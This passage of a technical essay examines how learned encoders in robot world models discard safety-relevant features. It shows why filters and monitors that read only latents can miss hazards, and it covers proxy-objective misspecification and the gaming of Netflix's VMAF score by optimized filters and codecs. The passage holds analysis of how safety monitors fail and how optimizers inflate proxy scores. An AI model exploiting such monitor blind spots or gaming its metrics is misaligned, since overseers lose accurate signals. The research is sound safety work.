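If $a$ is negative, the hidden variable grows. Take $a=-1$ and $\ell=0.5$, and suppose $x_1$ starts at zero and the controller does nothing. A system that starts with $x_2=0$ stays at $h=1$. If it starts with $x_2=0.01$, $h=1-0.005\,e^t$, which turns negative after about 5.3 units of time and reaches about −109 after ten. In both cases the latent and the action are zero throughout.

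A monitor that records every latent and every action therefore receives identical data from the safe system and the failing one, so it must produce the same output for both, whatever its memory or algorithm. The gap between the predicted and observed latent stays at zero. Toso and colleagues showed that a controller cannot stabilize a system through a latent that hides an unstable mode. The result here shows that such a monitor also cannot detect the failure.

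Mootz and colleagues give the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where the hazard is the cart running off the end of its track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed and discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position, so the latent and the action are enough to predict the pole's motion perfectly.

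Two simulated runs started with the same pole angle. One cart started at rest in the middle of the track, and the other started 1.5 metres from the middle, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latents were identical throughout. The first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

The proof requires the discarded variable to be completely hidden. If $x_2$ has a small influence on the latent, so that $\dot x_1=u+c\,x_2$, a monitor with memory can calculate $x_2=(\dot z-u)/c$. But with $c=0.01$, any error in measuring $\dot z$ becomes a hundred times larger in the result. Trained encoders probably leak some of what they discard, and Mootz and colleagues leave open how small the leak can be before noise makes it useless.

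### The fiber defect

Many omissions do less damage than this, and a filter can allow for them with a margin. Mootz and colleagues measure the size of that margin with a quantity they call the fiber defect. For each latent $z$, choose a reference state $x_z$ on its fiber. The defect is the largest amount by which safety can fall below that of the reference state:

$$D(z)=\sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z)-h(x)\big],$$

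where $x$ ranges over the states on the fiber that the system can actually reach.

Suppose a filter relies on a barrier function $\phi(z)$, which rates the safety of a latent, and the designer has made sure that $\phi(z)\le h(x_z)$ for every reference state. The true state is at most $D(z)$ less safe than the reference state, so $h(x)\ge\phi(z)-D(z)$. The latent model may also be wrong, which requires a second margin. If the barrier holds in the latent model and the system starts within the permitted region, the full bound is

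$$h(x)\ \ge\ \phi(z)-D(z)\ \ge\ -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest error in the latent model's prediction of how fast the latent changes, $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, and $\alpha$ limits how fast $\phi$ can fall under the filter. $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The right-hand side is negative, so the bound limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee $h\ge0$, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that the stricter version still works.

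The two-variable system shows how much a barrier can overstate safety without the second margin. The hidden variable $x_2$ now decays at a rate of $a=0.8$, with $b=1$ and $\ell=0.5$, and starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent stays at 0.5, so the barrier $\phi=1-z$ is also 0.5. In the worst reachable state, $x_2$ is 0.8 and the true safety is 0.1. The defect is 0.4, with $x_2=0$ as the reference.

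If the decay rate is 0.25 instead, the hidden variable climbs towards 2 and the worst-case safety approaches −0.5. The barrier still equals 0.5 and the latent model is still exact, so an engineer who watches only the latents cannot tell that anything has changed.

A defect can also be finite but too large for a filter to be useful. For the warehouse robot, let $h$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the stopping distance. If the latent omits a block that could be anywhere, then whenever the robot is moving, the fiber includes a state with the block just ahead, where $h$ is negative. A filter that fully allowed for this would never let the robot drive.

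### Which discarded directions are harmless

An encoder has to discard most of what the camera captures, and much of what it discards does not matter for safety. The defect is zero if $h$ is the same in every state on a fiber, as when the states differ only in the grain of the concrete floor and the grain does not affect the robot's grip.

A discarded variable can also affect safety without ruling out a guarantee. If it shrinks at a rate of at least $a$ when nothing drives it, starts no larger than $V_0$ and receives a push of at most $\kappa$ from the rest of the system, it never exceeds $V_0+\kappa/a$. The defect is then at most twice this bound multiplied by the steepest slope of $h$ along the fiber. In the example with $a=0.8$, this gives 1.4, well above the actual defect of 0.4. A designer who relied on the formula alone would conclude that the system had no safe range.

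A hidden variable may do limited harm even if it grows. If the safety function contains $\ell\tanh(x_2)$ instead of $\ell x_2$, the hidden variable $x_2$ can lower safety by at most $\ell$, so keeping $z$ at or below $1-\ell$ guarantees safety.

| Discarded variable | What a check on the latent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has no effect on safety | Safety, with no extra margin |
| Affects safety but dies out by itself | Safety, with a finite margin |
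| Grows, but its effect on safety levels off | Safety, with a finite margin |
| Grows and does unlimited harm, but influences the latent | Detection from past latents, if noise allows |
| Grows, does unlimited harm and never influences the latent | Nothing |

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues turn this into an exact test. The test assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that $h$ is a linear function plus a constant. A finite margin exists if $h$ does not depend on any mode that is both hidden and growing. If $h$ depends on such a mode, then under mild further conditions no continuous function of the latent can certify safety. The test requires one matrix decomposition and a check of whether certain vectors are perpendicular, so an engineer can run it before training a controller. The result applies to every controller that reads only the latents, with or without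 memory.

Safety requires less than stabilizing the system, which requires every growing mode to be visible. An encoder can meet the safety condition even if it hides a growing mode, as long as $h$ does not depend on that mode.

The test does not cover modes that neither grow nor decay, such as a drifting cart or a stationary block. For these, the designer has to work out directly which states each fiber can contain. The test also takes $h$ as given. If $h$ covers only collisions, an encoder that discards a patch of spilled oil passes as long as the oil cannot cause a collision, even if the robot might topple on it.

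### Sixty learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues also tested whether training can shrink the defect. They trained 60 small neural encoders on simulated runs of the cart and pole, each reducing the four state variables to two. For half of the encoders, the training loss had one term for predicting the latent and one for imitating an expert controller. The other half also had a safety-readout term, which penalized errors in recovering the cart's position from the latent and so gave position an explicit weight in the distortion measure. The safety function was 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end.

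| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Estimated latent-model error, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated latent-model error, range | 0.23–2.27 | 0.38–3.49 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable safety bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Both groups imitated the expert equally well. The latent-model error did not distinguish them, and on average it was slightly higher for the encoders with the safety readout. An engineer who picked encoders by prediction error could easily have chosen the wrong ones. The two groups' estimated defects did not overlap. A defect of 0.803 covers about four-fifths of the safety scale. For many of the encoders without the readout, the worst pairs had almost the same latent, although one cart was near the middle and the other was about 1.5 metres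 away.

A bound is usable if the estimated margins still permit a safe verdict for some range of cart positions. The number of encoders with a usable bound depends on the rate $\alpha$, which was 4 in the table. At $\alpha=1$, the margin for model error is four times as large and only 3 of the 30 readout encoders have a usable bound, so model error still matters when the defect is small. No other type of encoder has a usable bound at any rate tested.

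The experiment does not show that the readout made the cart safer. In 59 of the 60 cases the cart stayed on the track, because the controllers were imitating a good expert. The exception was an encoder without the readout, and in one of its runs the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier was still at 0.26.

The encoders also had an easier task than those in a typical world model, because they received the physical state directly instead of images. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defect from sampled states, which may miss the worst cases, and they did not build a working filter. The estimate is useful for comparing encoders at design time, if the designer has access to the true states.

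### What monitors of prediction error catch

Prediction error is still worth monitoring, because latent models go wrong in many ways that do leave a trace. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a filter around the distance

$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the latent that the model predicted and $z_t$ is the one inferred from the new observation. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction. It then searches that region for the latent with the lowest safety value and bases its decision on that value. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

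In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. Two other adaptive filters let it crash. One measured how much an ensemble of predictors disagreed, but all the predictors had been trained on the old speed and made the same wrong prediction. The other compared the learned safety value with its training target. This signal stayed at zero for several steps because both came from the same outdated model.

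Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded runs in which a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Their filter rescued many failing runs when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan and when the model received old camera images. With old images, the best competing method rescued half as many.

Ensembles have a further weakness when a model predicts many steps ahead. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks. Predicted sequences that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards latents that were common in training. The ensemble members agreed again on these latents, even though the predicted state had moved away from the true one. Checking predictions against each new observation avoids this problem.

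A check that compares the predicted latent with the observed one still depends on the encoder. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet and the robot slides further than expected. The latent includes the robot's position, so the observed latent differs from the predicted one and the error rises. But if there is a block ahead and the encoder leaves it out of the latent, the model predicts the latent for a clear floor, and the encoder produces the same latent from the next image. The error stays low until the block stops the robot.

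Searching around the prediction does not help before the collision either. The prediction error is small, so the search radius is small, and the clear floor and the blocked floor share one latent and therefore one safety value. In the two-variable system, $e_t$ is zero at every step while $h$ falls without limit. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

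A monitor on the latent can work very well if the encoder has kept the relevant detail. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables, where the usual failure was dropping the cable. They trained a small world model on the latents of a pretrained Cosmos encoder, using only runs without failures. A monitor based on the model's uncertainty classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, and one based on its latent prediction error classified 87.9%. The test set had only 16 runs. The model also received readings from the robot's joints, so the warning may not have come entirely from the images.

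### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector that flags inputs unlike the training data can miss unlisted hazards, though some engineers hope it will catch them. Such detectors usually measure how far an input's features are from familiar ones, so they cannot tell two inputs apart when the encoder gives both the same features.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell a dog from a cat. A standard detector using the classifier's features rated a dog as less familiar than an image from the trained classes only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. In larger experiments, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the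 unfamiliar images to train on. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder test sets, and Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves a related result for encoders trained without labels. Suppose the training task depends on one part of the input and the label depends on another, independent part. Then the most compact representation that suffices for the task contains no information about the label, and every detector that uses it fails. Similarly, the information-bottleneck encoder dropped the warehouse block because its target was the robot's position.

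Yang and colleagues tested this by training detectors on photographs of faces with some expressions and measuring how well they flagged faces with other expressions. Detectors trained without labels scored between 46% and 55% on the same ranking measure, while a simple detector based on a labelled classifier scored 71%. On car models, the scores were 51–54% and 69%, respectively. Detectors trained without labels do much better when the unfamiliar images come from a very different source, because many features then differ, so standard tests on such images are a poor guide to whether a detector would flag a small block on an otherwise familiar floor.

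### Checks that use the camera image

A monitor can avoid the fiber problem by reading the camera image itself. The simplest version decodes the latent and measures how much the decoded image differs from the camera image. If the encoder has dropped the block, the decoded image shows a clear floor where the camera image shows the block.

Ward and colleagues included a monitor of this kind among their baselines, using an autoencoder trained on normal runs. It classified only 61.0% of the test runs correctly and caught fewer than half of the failures. They suggest that their monitors did better because those monitors use past frames. The distortion measure may be another reason. In a monitor that adds up squared pixel errors, a missing object counts for as little as it did in the loss that allowed the encoder to drop it.

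In the warehouse, where badly reconstructed lighting can outweigh a missing block, an alarm that goes off in 1% of clear frames would miss more than half of the dropped blocks. If one frame in 1,000 contained a block, the alarm would go off falsely more than twenty times for every block it caught.

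## Whether the distortion measure is a specification of values

The claim that whoever picks the distortion measure decides what later components can act on is, so far, a claim about information. Turning it into a claim about values takes several steps:

1. An encoder with a limited rate has to leave out some features of the scene. An encoder with room to spare may still leave out features that do nothing to lower its training loss.
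2. The distortion measure ranks the features, so it settles which ones the encoder leaves out.
3. Planners, filters and monitors that read only the latent cannot detect a harm if the encoder has left out the features that reveal it.
4. Ranking harms by how much it matters to detect them is a value judgement.
5. Whoever chooses the distortion measure therefore specifies values, whether or not they mean to.

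No author appears to have made the whole argument, which combines separate results, but two papers come close. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that training for likelihood, reconstruction or visual fidelity may suppress the evidence that should change a vehicle's next action. They want safety to shape the representation from the start, but they do not describe the loss as a statement of values. Boge does describe loss functions this way in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, and one of the examples is an autoencoder that minimizes squared error. But the value at stake is scientific knowledge, and no robot acts on the autoencoder's latent representation.

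### Whether an encoder can keep everything useful

A good enough general-purpose encoder might not have to choose between hazards. Some information helps with almost any goal. For example, the fact that objects still exist when out of sight is useful to both a delivery robot and a surgical robot. If an encoder kept all such information, its loss would hardly reflect anyone's priorities.

In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) give reason to doubt that an encoder can serve every purpose. They treat the distortion function as an input to the compression problem and base theirs on value equivalence. If every policy and value function counts, only the true model satisfies that criterion. By the same logic, an encoder that serves every purpose can leave out almost nothing, but they assume that the real world is too complex for an agent to represent in full.

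An encoder that keeps what most purposes need is more realistic, but it ranks features by how many purposes they serve. Power lines matter a lot to a quadcopter but very little to most other machines, so the encoder would rank them low.

The objection does have force when bits are plentiful. Under reverse water-filling, once every feature gets some bits, the weights affect only how precisely the encoder records each one. The argument is therefore considerably weaker when the rate is generous and every feature has some weight, though a higher rate does not help a feature whose weight is zero.

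### What else decides which features survive

The second premise is too strong, because the distortion measure is only one of several reasons an encoder's output omits information. If a camera cannot register the temperature of a pan, no loss function can repair that omission.

Training minimizes an average over the data, so the data and the loss jointly determine how much a missing block counts in the warehouse example. With plain squared error and the water level at 0.5, the ideal coder starts to record the block once it appears in about 1.8% of frames, 18 times as often as before. The encoder that ranks directions by variance needs a block in about 15% of frames. An engineer could therefore collect more frames with blocks instead of raising the weight, but extra frames do not help if the loss gives collisions zero weight. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* criticizes the more general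 assumption that values enter a machine-learning system only through its data and the decisions people make with its outputs. That assumption overlooks the design choices in between.

Suitable data were not enough in one case from particle physics. In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder on 40-by-40-pixel images of jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. The latent had 32 numbers, and the loss was mean squared error. Physicists hoped that such a network would reveal signs of new physics by reconstructing unfamiliar jets badly. After training on ordinary jets, it did flag jets from top quarks, which have a more complex structure. After training on top-quark jets, it should have flagged ordinary ones, but it did worse than random guessing. It had learned to reproduce the few brightest pixels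 and ignore most of the others, so it reconstructed simple images well even when they were unfamiliar.

Boge blames the loss, because improving the bright pixels lowers squared error fastest. But Finke and colleagues report that late in training, the dim pixels made up most of the remaining error. Encoding them would then have lowered the loss further, but the network seemed stuck in a local minimum. On this account, squared error led the network to favor the bright pixels, and the training procedure failed to correct this. The remedy worked in both directions, but it changed the brightness scale of the images as well as the loss.

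A network can also keep information that its loss does not reward. Boge's other example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its loss rewards geometric accuracy and has no term for the physical mechanism by which a protein folds. In a 2022 study that Boge cites, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave the model single sequences with decoy structures, and its confidence closely tracked how near each decoy was to the real structure. They concluded that it had learned something like an energy function. A feature can survive if it helps to predict other features whose errors the loss penalizes. An engineer can therefore predict from the loss function what training favors keeping, but has to test the encoder to find out what it kept.

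### From missing features to undetected harms

The third premise is the best supported, by Mootz and colleagues' proof about filters that read only the latent. The premise does not apply to a filter with its own encoder or sensor, and it is weaker if the latent retains a faint trace of the hazard.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a car about to turn left across traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear. A pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction is less likely, but that possibility may determine whether the car can safely accelerate. If the model has dropped information about which areas are hidden from view, a risk score added later cannot reliably reconstruct it. Better-calibrated probabilities do not help either, because the pedestrian is not among the possibilities the model represents.

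### An incomplete proxy

The closest formal parallel comes from research on reward functions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot that optimizes a proxy covering only $J<L$ of them. In their example, the robot is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.

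The model assumes that the designer's utility $U(s)$ and the resource use $C(s)$ both rise with every attribute. $C(s)$ must stay at or below zero, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The model also assumes that every attribute has a minimum, that the proxy rises with each attribute it covers, and that the robot keeps raising the proxy until it can raise it no further.

Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score.

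In the recommender example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares may be at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

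The model translates fairly directly to an encoder:

| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model | Encoder |
|---|---|
| Attributes the designer cares about | Accuracy on each feature of the scene |
| Limited resources | Limited bits |
| Proxy utility | Low distortion |
| Omitted attribute | Feature with zero weight |
| An attribute's minimum | No information about the feature |

Suppose the warehouse encoder's loss gives zero weight to the robot's position and a weight of 1 to brightness and floor grain. With three bits per frame, the ideal encoder spends about 2.6 bits on brightness, 0.4 on the grain and none on the position. The position error rises from 0.5 to 2, the full variance of the position. This corresponds to an omitted attribute at its minimum. The combined error on brightness and grain falls from 0.9 to 0.45, so the encoder has improved by its own measure.

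The proof of Theorem 1 carries over only when the encoder has no spare capacity, because then any bit used to encode the position could have reduced the measured error elsewhere. If the latent has a fixed size and spare room, dropping the position does not help reduce the measured error, and the encoder may keep or lose the position by chance during training.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its meta-review lists the paper's applicability to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. The paper's assumption of a single limited resource is easier to accept for an encoder, whose resource is bits that engineers can measure, than for a recommender's effect on a community.

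Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The equivalent for an encoder is to limit the error on every feature, such as each pixel, but this uses many bits.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently does the most good. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and the designer can see the full state of the world at each revision. An engineer who looks only at latents and average losses can't see which features are missing, so each revision would need a comparison with the original camera images.

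### Where the parallel breaks

The comparison is weaker for how much harm an omission can do. Recorded video is a passive source, meaning that the decoder's output doesn't affect the next frame. If the latent lacks the robot's position, the decoder can output the average position, and the expected squared error is the variance, 2. Ignoring a feature then does no more harm than guessing it. The minimum is not low enough for Theorem 2 to apply, so the harm has a limit, although that limit may be high if errors in the feature are very harmful.

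This limit depends on the decoder guessing sensibly, and a loss that gives a feature zero weight does nothing to ensure that. Niesen and colleagues find another case where the limit fails. If the design measure is squared error but the users' loss grows with the fourth power of the error, a code that meets the target can have an arbitrarily high loss for users, even with a passive source, unless the target is so strict that only an optimal code can meet it.

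In a control loop, the robot's actions determine what it encounters next. An error in an unstable, hidden variable grows, and the resulting harm can grow without limit, as in Mootz and colleagues' two-variable system. A planner may also do worse than guessing. Driving around a block takes time, so nothing leads a planner that minimizes travel time and cannot detect blocks to leave room for one. The reasoning of Theorem 1 also applies here, with time as the resource and clearance as the omitted attribute.

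Control also makes small errors in a specification more dangerous. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. A proxy reward gives the intermediate state one-twentieth of the goal's reward. The agent has to wait a long time after reaching the goal before it can try again, so it gets more proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. In the passive Gaussian case, by contrast, a feature whose weight is 10% too low loses less than a tenth of a bit, provided it still gets some bits and the water level stays the same.

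### Whose judgement it is

Engineers accept that the choice of distortion measure depends on purpose. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the measure as reflecting an application's notion of reconstruction quality. If the application can injure people, a reasonable notion of quality has to account for which injuries the system can foresee. Similarly, the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the loss function as a formal statement of the learning goal and suggests that safety-oriented systems may need one that penalizes harmful errors.

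Some modellers rank harms openly. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease* (2025) evaluates vaccination plans with a loss that has three terms: the total burden of illness, inequality in who suffers from infection, and inequality in who suffers from the vaccine's side effects. The paper defines an "ethical framework" as a choice of weights for these terms. If both inequality weights are zero, the best plan minimizes total illness. Anyone who disagrees with that priority can propose different weights.

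The argument that a distortion measure acts as a safety specification does not require the encoder to have goals. People who choose squared pixel error are not stating their values, and the loss is a tool for adjusting the network's parameters. There is no reason to think that the finished network has accurate pixels as a goal. A smoke alarm has no goals either, but whoever sets its sensitivity decides how many missed fires to accept in return for fewer false alarms.

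The fourth premise, however, does not fully support the conclusion. A ranking of harms is a value judgement if someone makes it deliberately. An engineer who picked squared error because it is easy to minimize has not judged that blocks are unimportant. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the choice affects the system just as a deliberate ranking would. "Specification" is a fair word for this, since a specification can have consequences that its author never considered. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe the same kind of failure in optimization generally, where misspecified values can omit some imperatives or include them incorrectly.

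Even the weaker conclusion might seem empty, because almost every design choice affects something people value. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg addresses this worry with a distinction from the philosopher Ward. In a causal sense, a choice is value-laden if values helped cause it or if it affects things people care about. Any machine-learning system in use is trivially value-laden in this sense. In a more informative sense, a choice is value-laden if values supply the reasons that motivated the designer or the reasons that would justify the choice.

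Sterkenburg's main example is an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers wanted few misclassified digits, but their training method needed a loss with well-behaved derivatives, which a count of mistakes does not have, so they used mean squared error. Sterkenburg calls choices like this "epistemically unforced", because the aim of accuracy does not determine them and practical convenience helps to settle them. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with ethical and social values.

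For encoders, the causal sense is too broad to be useful. Looking only at the designer's actual reasons would be too narrow, since it would exclude the cases of most concern, in which the engineers never thought about hazards.

### A test

The claim that a distortion measure specifies values has a definite meaning if it can be tested by checking whether changing only the measure changes which hazards the system can avoid. An engineer would train two encoders with the same data, sensors, architecture and rate but different distortion measures, then build the same kind of planner and safety filter on each. If both systems avoid the same hazards, the choice between the measures was purely technical in that setting. If they differ by more than retraining with a new random seed would produce, the choice determined which harms the system could prevent.

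Multiplying every weight by ten under a fixed bit budget fails the test because the allocation stays the same. Raising the weight on the warehouse block from 1 to 3 makes the ideal coder record nearly every block, so this change passes if the robot's planner can use the information.

Experiments with trained networks give mixed results. In Toso and colleagues' CartPole experiment, the choice of loss determined whether the linear controller worked but made no difference to the sampling planner. Whether the distortion measure acts as a specification of values can therefore depend on which component reads the latent. Mootz and colleagues' safety readout changed which hazards a filter could rule out but did not clearly change which ones the system avoided. The jet autoencoder is not a clean test because the remedy also changed the images.

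Ma and colleagues propose a related check for deciding which hazards to include. An engineer holds the task, the possible actions, the time horizon and the safety requirements fixed, then adds or removes one credible future. That future is relevant to the decision if the change affects how the actions rank, which of them are admissible or what evidence is needed to act. When removing a future, the engineer has to specify how its probability is reassigned, because the result can depend on that choice.

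The distortion measure is part of the network's objective, unlike the learning rate, which affects how well the network meets that objective. A badly trained encoder also loses hazards, so the learning rate might seem to pass the test too, but such an encoder has a high loss, and better training can fix it. The ideal coder that drops the block has the lowest loss available at its rate, so better training on the same objective would bring a real network closer to dropping the block too.

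### Why the specification is hard to see

Even when the loss function is public, its implied weights may be hidden. Code that computes squared error doesn't show how heavily the loss penalizes a missing block relative to bad lighting, so somebody has to calculate or measure it. The public-health modellers avoid this problem by rescaling each term of their loss to run from 0 to 1 before they apply the weights.

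Engineers also tend to choose losses for simplicity, sharp pictures or stable training, which have nothing to do with hazards. The white paper on certified systems lists the amount of computation and performance on new data among the considerations, alongside harmful errors. The people who build the robot may not even make the choice, because a team that freezes a pretrained video encoder uses weights that another organization trained for its own purposes.

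Missing every warehouse block raises the average distortion by only about 0.3%, so the failure is hard to detect from the average loss. Codes with the same score can also differ in where their errors fall. Niesen and colleagues work through a source with two Gaussian components of equal variance and a design measure that weights them equally. Suppose the harm to users is 100 times the squared error in one component, but only equal to the squared error in the other. If the measured distortion is $D$, an ideal code causes harm of $50.5D$. A code that uses about 0.7 bits more than the minimum rate can have the same measured distortion and cause harm of about $90D$, because most of its error is in the component where errors do more harm.

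Ordinary testing can also miss the omission if the tests cover only cases in which the encoder happens to work. Earlier studies of jet autoencoders reported promising results, and Finke and colleagues reproduced them. The weakness appeared only when they swapped the two kinds of jet.

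## What happens when a distortion measure is optimized hard

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns a robot that raises its proxy as far as it can. Image and video engineers have done something similar for years by tuning codecs (paired encoders and decoders for storing or sending pictures) against numerical quality scores. Some then ask viewers whether the pictures look better.

### Netflix's quality score

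Netflix released VMAF, a quality score for video, in 2016. According to *VMAF explained*, a guide from the video software company Fora Soft, VMAF uses several simple measurements to compare each compressed frame with the original. A model that Netflix fitted to human ratings then combines these measurements into a score from 0 to 100. Subtracting the score from 100 gives a distortion measure.

Unlike older measures, VMAF could go up when someone altered the picture. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, traces this to two of its measurements. One of them, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the information in the original reaches the viewer's eye through the copy. Let $k$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of a patch of the original, and $g$ the factor by which the copy scales the patch's contrast. If the copy adds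 no noise,

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\log_2(1+g^2k)}{\log_2(1+k)}.$$

Compression usually removes contrast, so $g$ and the measurement are both below 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 at $k=15$ raises the measurement to 1.28, as though the copy held 28% more information about the scene than the original.

Li measured how enhancement changes the VMAF score of one test frame, with the usual cap of 100 turned off. The untouched frame scored 97.4 when compared with itself. Sharpening raised the score to 112.0, and histogram equalization, which spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast, raised it to 144.0. Netflix allowed such gains because mild enhancement can please viewers, but Li concedes that VMAF tends to overestimate quality when engineers enhance a video too much.

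Google had by then added a mode to libaom, its encoder for the AV1 video format, that processes frames to increase their VMAF score. On the test frame, libaom scored 104.8 with this mode and 95.1 without it.

*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021 preprint) describes a search over 618 videos, using a genetic algorithm, for the settings of common image filters that would raise the VMAF score most. The largest gain was 218.8%. The most effective filter, which boosts contrast separately in each part of the frame, had a median gain of 50%. When a score rose by more than 50%, the picture usually looked worse.

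They also showed pairs of images to 114 people. Viewers chose the original over the filtered version in 58% of direct comparisons, although the filters had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. With most of the filters, visual quality fell or stayed the same. One tone-mapping filter ranked above the original, so a higher score sometimes accompanied a picture that people liked more, though not a more faithful one.

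### The version made to resist this

Netflix responded with a variant called "no enhancement gain", or NEG. It limits $g$ to 1 and puts a similar limit on the second measurement, which tracks lost detail, so a copy cannot exceed the original. In Li's tests, the scores dropped to 85.3 for the sharpened frame and 78.7 for the equalized one. The ordinary libaom setting now scored higher than the VMAF mode, at 93.4 against 87.7. On videos with only compression and scaling errors, NEG agreed with human ratings about as well as VMAF had.

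The limit blocked the easiest way to inflate the score, but not every way. Siniukov and colleagues raised VMAF NEG scores by up to 21.9% (23.6% in the preprint). Their best method combined sharpening with gamma correction, which changes the brightness of mid-tones. It raised scores by only about 6% on average, and the pictures lost less quality than those tuned for the original VMAF.

These hand-designed filters had a few settings each, whereas a neural network has millions of adjustable parameters. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three trained image codecs to raise NEG directly, adjusting either the encoder or the decoder and holding the other fixed. The table gives results for one codec, Cheng2020, at nearly constant bitrate. PSNR is squared error on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared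 error.

| Part that training changed | Distortion in the loss | PSNR (dB) | NEG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.55 | 79.78 |
| Encoder | NEG only | 29.22 | 82.83 |
| Decoder | NEG only | 13.86 | 85.10 |
| Encoder | 20% squared error, 40% MS-SSIM, 40% NEG | 31.10 | 81.65 |
| Decoder | 10% squared error, 10% MS-SSIM, 80% NEG | 31.09 | 81.82 |

When NEG was the only distortion measure, the decoder's score rose by five points while its squared error grew nearly sixtyfold. Horizontal lines and ringing covered the pictures. The other two codecs produced checkerboard patterns, and the PSNR of one fell even more, from 35.20 to 13.61. Most of the damage came from the last few layers of the decoder. In Cheng2020, retraining the final layer alone did about as much harm as retraining an earlier layer with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

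For a world model, the result of fine-tuning the encoder matters more, because fine-tuning the decoder leaves the encoder unchanged and so cannot remove anything from the latent. Fine-tuning the encoder raised squared error by about 70%, far less than the sixtyfold increase, perhaps because the encoder could change the image only through a decoder trained on the old latents. This limit does not apply to a system that trains both parts together.

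Fingscheidt and colleagues propose to mix three measures in the loss:

$$R+\lambda\big[\alpha\,\text{MSE}+\beta\beta'(1-\text{MS-SSIM})+\gamma\gamma'(100-\text{NEG})\big].$$

$R$ is the bitrate, MSE is mean squared error, and MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images at several scales. The constants $\beta'$ and $\gamma'$ make the three terms comparable in size, so $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which sum to 1, are their shares. The best shares were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the encoder and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the decoder. Giving squared error and MS-SSIM a 10% share each was enough to prevent the decoder's collapse. But Fingscheidt and colleagues ranked the mixtures by the same three measures they had trained on, and they inspected sample images themselves instead of asking a panel of viewers.

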